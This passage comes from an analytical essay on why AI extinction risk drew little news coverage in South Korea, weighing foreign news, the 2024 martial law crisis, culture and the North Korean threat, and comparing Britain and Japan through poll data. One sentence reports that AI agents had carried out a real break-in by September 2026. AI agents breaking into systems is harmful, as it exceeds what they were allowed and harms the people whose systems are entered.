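The pattern continued on 1 December, when Jin, in an article for AI Post, contrasted Americans trembling at the thought that AI would destroy humanity with Chinese taxi drivers watching AI dramas. The article's summary cites a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, in which 93% of Chinese respondents were optimistic and 74% of Americans were anxious. The headline presents extinction as an American worry, and neither the headline nor the summary mentions South Korea.

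But foreign news can still get heavy coverage. Korean newspapers wrote constantly about ChatGPT and Nvidia, which are also American. The Seoul summit brought the subject to South Korea without making extinction a major theme. Germans and Spaniards heard about the same American companies, yet Politico's poll found strong support for a pause in both countries.

A better version of this explanation is that foreign news drew sustained attention only when South Korea had a clear stake in it. Nvidia's success meant orders for Korean memory chips, so journalists had a reason to follow it every day. The 2023 warnings included no specific request to South Korea. In September 2026, Samsung and SK hynix shares fell sharply after Amodei's call to slow down, and the government had to decide whether to join a slowdown. By then, AI agents had also carried out a real break-in.

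This explains the change better than any alternative, because the foreign news itself had changed. The break-in, the warnings by company insiders and the danger to Korean exports all came within about two months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

### Martial law

President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, six days after the Korean AISI opened. Parliament voted to lift it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and Koreans elected Lee Jae-myung in June.

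The martial law crisis was so large that it must have taken space from other news. In one small example, Park's report on Yuval Noah Harari's visit in March 2025 moved from the dangers of AI to the attempt to impose martial law. The crisis may also have deprived the new safety institute of publicity in its first months, though no study seems to have measured this.

But extinction had already been a minor subject for the eighteen months between the 2023 statement and martial law. The National Assembly also kept working on AI during the crisis, and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 23 days after the declaration of martial law. If legislators had time for a general AI law during an impeachment, the crisis does not explain why they paid so little attention to extinction risk.

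Martial law may have reduced the already limited coverage of extinction risk for about six months, but the evidence doesn't support a larger effect. If martial law was the cause of the limited coverage, coverage should also have recovered after the election. Yet the Asia Business Daily covered the October 2025 superintelligence statement without Korean views, much as it had covered the earlier warnings.

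### Attitudes, culture and North Korea

One speculative cultural explanation is that Koreans paid little attention to AI extinction because they already lived with a nuclear threat. People who have heard threats from North Korea all their lives might learn to ignore talk of mass death. Another is that Koreans like new technology too much to fear it.

Both explanations predict little fear, but most people in every Hankook Research poll felt afraid. They were also hopeful, and many must have felt both, since the two figures for 2025 add up to 139%. The technology might still excite Koreans more than it frightens them.

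Hankook Research's detailed results allow two rough tests of the North Korean explanation:

- **Age.** Older people have lived with the threat for longer, so they should be less afraid if familiarity dulls fear. In fact, 66% of people aged 70 or over felt afraid of advances in AI, compared with 46% of those aged 18 to 29.
- **Distance.** Seoul is close to the border, while Busan is at the other end of the country. Fear was almost the same in Seoul (58%) and in the region around Busan (59%).

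Neither test is decisive. Young people use AI more, which may make them less afraid of it, and the regional samples are small. The question also covers fear of AI in general, so it could miss indifference to extinction specifically. Still, the available data do not support the explanation's predictions.

Choi describes policy towards North Korea as one of the things Koreans disagree about most, with conservatives favouring a hard line and progressives favouring better relations. Since they argue so much about this danger, it is not obvious that they have become numb to danger in general.

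Comparisons of national culture can also draw too much from a small finding. Gaya Nadarajan, an associate professor at Sungkyunkwan University, compared students in South Korea and Canada. According to Choi, the Korean students objected less to using AI for their work and were more likely to see it as a learning aid. This might be a real difference in attitudes to AI, but a student who sees nothing wrong with using a chatbot for an essay may still worry that superintelligence will kill everyone.

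Like the other constant causes, culture cannot explain the timing, because Korean culture did not change between 8 and 12 September 2026. The polls published in November also suggest that extinction headlines did not turn people against AI in general, since many still trusted it to help decide political questions and even court cases. Those answers may reflect low trust in politicians and judges more than confidence in AI.

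### Britain and Japan

Britain had several of the same conditions as South Korea but discussed existential risk earlier and more openly. Japan shares more of those conditions, including distance from the main AI companies, but had no martial law.

| Condition | South Korea | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government wants AI to bring growth and national strength | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public worries about nearer harms | Yes | Yes | Yes, though comparable figures are lacking |
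| Organisations devoted to existential risk or alignment | None with a visible role in the debate | Several, including a Cambridge centre founded in 2012 | At least one, the AI Alignment Network |
| Leading frontier developer based in the country | No | Yes, Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | No |
| North Korean nuclear threat | Yes | Not a major daily concern | Yes |
| Martial law in 2024 | Yes | No | No |

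British polling is evidence against the idea that concern about nearer harms leaves no room for concern about extinction. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. Politico's September poll found that almost two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. About 51% of Britons supported a pause, the highest share among the six countries polled.

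Those figures do not prove that Britons had always been more afraid of extinction than Koreans. Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, immediately after Amodei's essay, and did not cover South Korea or Japan. Koreans might have given much the same answers if asked that week.

Britain's specialists are a more likely explanation for the difference before 2026. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had worked on existential risk since 2005, and Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, British journalists and officials could consult people who had studied the subject for years. Many of the important books and papers were also in English, and DeepMind's head office was in London. Any of these might explain why the British government took the lead at Bletchley, but comparing two countries is not enough to separate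 their effects.

Japan would be the more useful comparison because it has fewer of these advantages. South Korea had at least as many signatories of the extinction statement per person as Japan did. This suggests that specialist interest was similarly small in both countries, though signatures are a poor measure of public debate.

Surveys do not establish why extinction risk was a minor subject for so long. In *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, Tanibe (2026) studied how Japanese citizens perceive risks from AI, mainly the use of personal data and unforeseen problems. People who imagined AI as making decisions according to rules were more worried about unforeseen risks. This worry is fairly close to that of alignment researchers, but it does not measure concern about extinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that Southeast Asians were the most optimistic about AI and that North Americans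 and Europeans were more sceptical, but these results are little evidence of opinion in Japan or South Korea.

A count of Japanese newspaper articles on AI extinction risk from 2023 to 2025 would be a good test of these explanations. If Japanese newspapers covered the subject as rarely as South Korean ones did, martial law would not be needed to explain South Korea's sparse coverage, and the shortage of specialists and the foreign origin of the warnings would look more important. If Japanese newspapers covered it much more often, neither of those two conditions would be enough to explain the sparse coverage in South Korea, because Japan shared both.
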